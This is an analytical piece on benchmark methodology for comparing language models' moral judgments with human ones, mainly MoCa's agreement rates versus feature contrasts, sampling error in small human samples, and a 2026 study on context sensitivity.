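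For social status, the response format alone can determine whether a model appears to agree with people. People's AMCE is about 0.3 in favour of high-status characters, so a model that ignores status differs from them by about 0.3. But that model would match the most common human answer on the sliders, where many of the same visitors asked for equal treatment.

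## One set of stories scored both ways

Most evaluations report either levels or contrasts, so when two of them disagree, the reason could be that they used different models, cases or people. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored the same answers both ways. It took stories from psychology papers, some about causation and some about morality. The moral stories are 62 dilemmas from four papers, and each dilemma is followed by a question about whether the protagonist's conduct was permissible.

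Participants on Prolific gave 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. They lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Each judged five or six stories, so roughly 260 to 310 people supplied the moral answers. They answered in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so AI-written answers are very unlikely.

Each story has labels for up to five features. In one, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in a building, and the agent can save the others by killing him first. The harm is a means of saving the others, requires personal force, and is inevitable because the teenager would die anyway. The other two features are whether the agent benefits and whether the agent intervenes on the threat (such as a hijacked plane) or on its potential victims.

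### Agreement in three classes

Nie and colleagues classed each story as "yes" if more than 60% of people called the conduct permissible, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. That gave 23 yes stories, 10 no and 29 ambiguous. The agreement rate is the share of stories for which the model's answer falls in the same class as people's.

GPT-4 had an agreement rate of 41.9%, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) had 40.3%, and the first version of Claude had 37.1%. These models are long out of date, but their scores still show how the measure works.

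A model that answered "not sure" to everything would match all 29 ambiguous stories and score 46.8%, better than GPT-4. A model that always answered yes or no could score at most 33 out of 62, or 53%. To do well, a model has to say it is unsure wherever people disagree, but disagreement is different from uncertainty, since every person in an evenly divided group may be certain.

One of the team's experiments shows how misleading the score can be. An automated search for better prompts found that telling an older GPT-3.5 model "James is a consequentialist" raised its agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%. But the prompt also made the model worse at distinguishing the yes stories from the no stories. Given one of each, the model favoured the yes story about 67% of the time with the original prompt and 46% with the new one, slightly worse than chance. The new prompt may just have pushed the model's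 probabilities towards 50%, which earns credit on the ambiguous stories.

That second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.74 for GPT-4. The public code and data release, cicl-stanford's *MoCa*, recommends AUC as the main score and agreement as a secondary one. But AUC excludes the ambiguous stories and includes only 10 "no" stories.

### The same answers as contrasts

Nie and colleagues measured contrasts by calculating an AMCE for each feature, which here is the difference in the average share of yes answers between the feature's two versions.

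| Feature | People's usual tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force or a device | Object more to personal force | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so |
| Means or side effect | Object more to harm as a means | No model clearly did so |
| Avoidable or inevitable harm | Object more to avoidable harm | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude did so much more than the others |
| Agent benefits, or only others do | Accept more when the agent benefits | ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |
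| Intervening on the threat or on victims | Prefer intervening on the threat | GPT-4 may have, but the result was unclear |

Misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain the larger models' disagreements with people. Nie and colleagues asked models to explain their answers to ten moral stories that they had "got wrong". GPT-4 and ChatGPT never misstated the facts, while Claude did in two stories and a much smaller model in three. The explanations suggested that the chat models tended to choose inaction whatever the circumstances, even when acting would have saved more people, and a model that chooses inaction in both versions of a case shows no contrast between them.

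### Why one score doesn't give the other

Agreement depends only on whether an answer falls below 40%, between 40% and 60%, or above 60%, while a contrast depends on the distance between answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and two models judge two versions of a story, one with personal force and one without.

| | Device | Personal force | Contrast | Classes shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
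| People | 90% | 62% | 28 points | |
| Model A | 58% | 30% | 28 points | 0 of 2 |
| Model B | 65% | 90% | −25 points | 2 of 2 |

Personal force changes Model A's judgments exactly as it changes people's, but those judgments never fall in the same class as people's. Model B's judgments always fall in the same class, though personal force shifts them in the opposite direction.

A model with an average error of zero would also match people's contrasts, but in practice the errors are too large to guarantee that the contrasts are close. GPT-4's answers were 31 points from people's on average. If its answers to both halves of a comparison were off by that much in opposite directions, its contrast would differ from people's by 62 points.

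The real scores show the same separation. ChatGPT and Claude differed by only 3 points on agreement, or two stories. But ChatGPT shared people's aversion to personal force and Claude did not. Claude also seemed to favour actions that benefit the agent, while ChatGPT favoured those that benefit others.

### Twenty-five answers per story

With 25 answers, the standard error of a share near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10

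or 10 points. That is the whole distance from the middle of the ambiguous band to its edge, so even another 25 people from the same population would often put a story in a different class. The table assumes that people answer independently.

| True share saying yes | True class | Chance that 25 answers give this class | Chance that two groups of 25 give different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ambiguous | 77% | 38% |
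| 60% | Ambiguous, just | 56% | 50% |
| 70% | Yes | 81% | 31% |
| 80% | Yes | 98% | 3% |

A researcher who replaced the Prolific participants with 25 randomly chosen adults per story would see many classes change, but couldn't tell whether the new population or chance caused the changes. With 400 answers per story, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points.

A real difference between populations would add to this noise. How many stories would change class depends on their exact shares, which evaluators can calculate from the individual votes in cicl-stanford. The class totals are enough for an estimate. Shares based on 25 answers move in steps of 4 points, so an ambiguous story has one of six values, from 40% to 60%. If the national sample were 5 points stricter, stories at 40% and 44% would drop into the "no" class. If the 29 ambiguous stories are spread evenly over the six values, that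 is about 10 stories. Another two or so would drop from "yes" to "ambiguous".

| National sample compared with Prolific | Leave the ambiguous class | Enter it | Total changing class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points stricter | 10 | 2 | 12 of 62 (19%) |
| 10 points stricter | 14 or 15 | 5 | 19 of 62 (31%) |
| 5 points more permissive | 10 | 1 | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| 10 points more permissive | 14 or 15 | 2 | 16 or 17 of 62 (27%) |

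These estimates are probably a little low, because stories in the yes and no classes probably cluster near the ambiguous band rather than spread evenly out to 100% and 0%.

A 5-point shift could therefore move GPT-4's score by up to 19 points in either direction, though gains and losses would normally offset each other. The model that always says "not sure" would fare worse, falling from 47% to about 31% if people were 10 points stricter. Such shifts would affect a benchmark much less if it kept only items on which people nearly agree, but almost half of these stories are in the range where opinion is most divided.

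Contrasts in people's answers are far more stable than their absolute levels. A shift that affects every story equally cancels out, and chance matters less because each average combines many answers. The personal-force comparison appears to use 24 stories and 600 human answers on each side, so sampling people adds a standard error of at most 3 points. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were averse to personal force, as people were, and that match in direction would very probably hold for a national sample.

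### How far to trust the contrasts

The stories are a bigger problem for the contrasts than the people are. The Moral Machine assigned features to dilemmas at random, but the researchers who wrote the stories in MoCa's source papers chose them on purpose. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing on many papers makes the mix of features close to random, but acknowledge that their selection could bias the results. The argument is weaker for the moral half, which draws on four papers, than for the causal half, which draws on 20.

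When two features vary together across stories, their effects are hard to separate. In one pair of stories about a burning building, one version involves harm as a means and personal force, while the other involves harm as a side effect and no personal force. Their average ratings in the original study were 3.40 and 5.28, respectively, and either feature could account for the gap. For example, 75% of the personal-force stories and 50% of the others might involve harm as a means. If using someone as a means lowered acceptance by 20 points, then 0.25 × 20 = 5 points of the apparent effect of personal force would be due to harm as a means.

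The story also affects how much people themselves care whether harm is a means or a side effect. In a pair of trolley stories from another of the source papers, changing the deaths from a side effect to a means lowered the average rating only from 4.85 to 4.74.

There are also few stories per feature, and each chat model gave one answer per story and prompt. The team tried sampling 10 answers to a few stories at a high temperature, got the same reply every time, and from then on treated each answer as certain. A model's share for a story is thus 0%, 100% or, if it said "not sure", 50%. The means comparison seems to rest on 30 stories of one kind and 18 of the other. If the model says yes about half the time, the standard error of its contrast is about

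√(0.25/30 + 0.25/18) = 0.15

and the 95% interval extends roughly 29 points either way. By comparison, people's gap on Klein and colleagues' looping track was 11 points. A model with exactly the human preference for side effects would usually have shown no clear preference in this test. For intervening on threats or victims, with apparently only 10 labelled stories, the interval is more than twice as wide.

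The claim that no model clearly prefers harm as a side effect to harm as a means doesn't depend on the human sample, but it is weak evidence that the models lack the preference. The same June 2023 version of GPT-4 rated harm as a means less permissible on the matched stories that Fränken and colleagues used. Those harms were mild and the answers were ratings, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, the most likely explanation is that MoCa had too few stories to detect the effect.

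Some models may also have failed to recognize the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. When Nie and colleagues gave an older GPT-3.5 model the relevant passage and asked which kind of harm it described, the model was right 58% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. It did better on personal force, at 73%.

### Newer models

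Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the moral half of the stories on models from 2025 or 2026. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult reasoning tests from Google DeepMind, reuses some of the stories about causation but not the moral ones.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reused the scoring method's three classes on dilemmas from MoralChoice, the collection that also supplied OMIT. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma: one that spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, one that described the victims' suffering vividly, and one that replaced strangers with family or friends. The 22 models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, answered each version 60 times, with different question formats and both orders of the options, so the results don't rest on a single answer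 per story.

The variations typically made models 5 to 15 points more willing to break the rule. Strict and permissive models shifted by about the same amount, so a model's level poorly predicted its contrast. This comparison is only between models, so it doesn't require a human sample.

To compare the models with people, 132 participants judged 20 of the dilemmas, and each participant saw only one version of a given dilemma. The table shows how often the best-matching model from each provider fell in the same class as people on the original dilemmas, and how closely its shifts correlated with people's shifts.

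| Model | Agreement | Benefits | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small older model, had the lowest agreement and two of the highest correlations. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two kinds of alignment are largely detached.

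The human data in these correlations are very noisy, however. If equal numbers of participants saw each of the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. The standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma would then be around 12 points, as large as the biggest average shift the survey found. Even a model that shifted exactly as the whole population does would correlate only moderately with such data. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only three of the 18 in the table do.

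Sauter and Schirmer also report that people responded most to relationships (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), while most models responded most to benefits. The gap between the two human figures, averaged over 20 dilemmas, has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a new sample from the same population or a national sample could reverse their order. The evidence is much stronger that people shift in the same direction as the models under all three variations.
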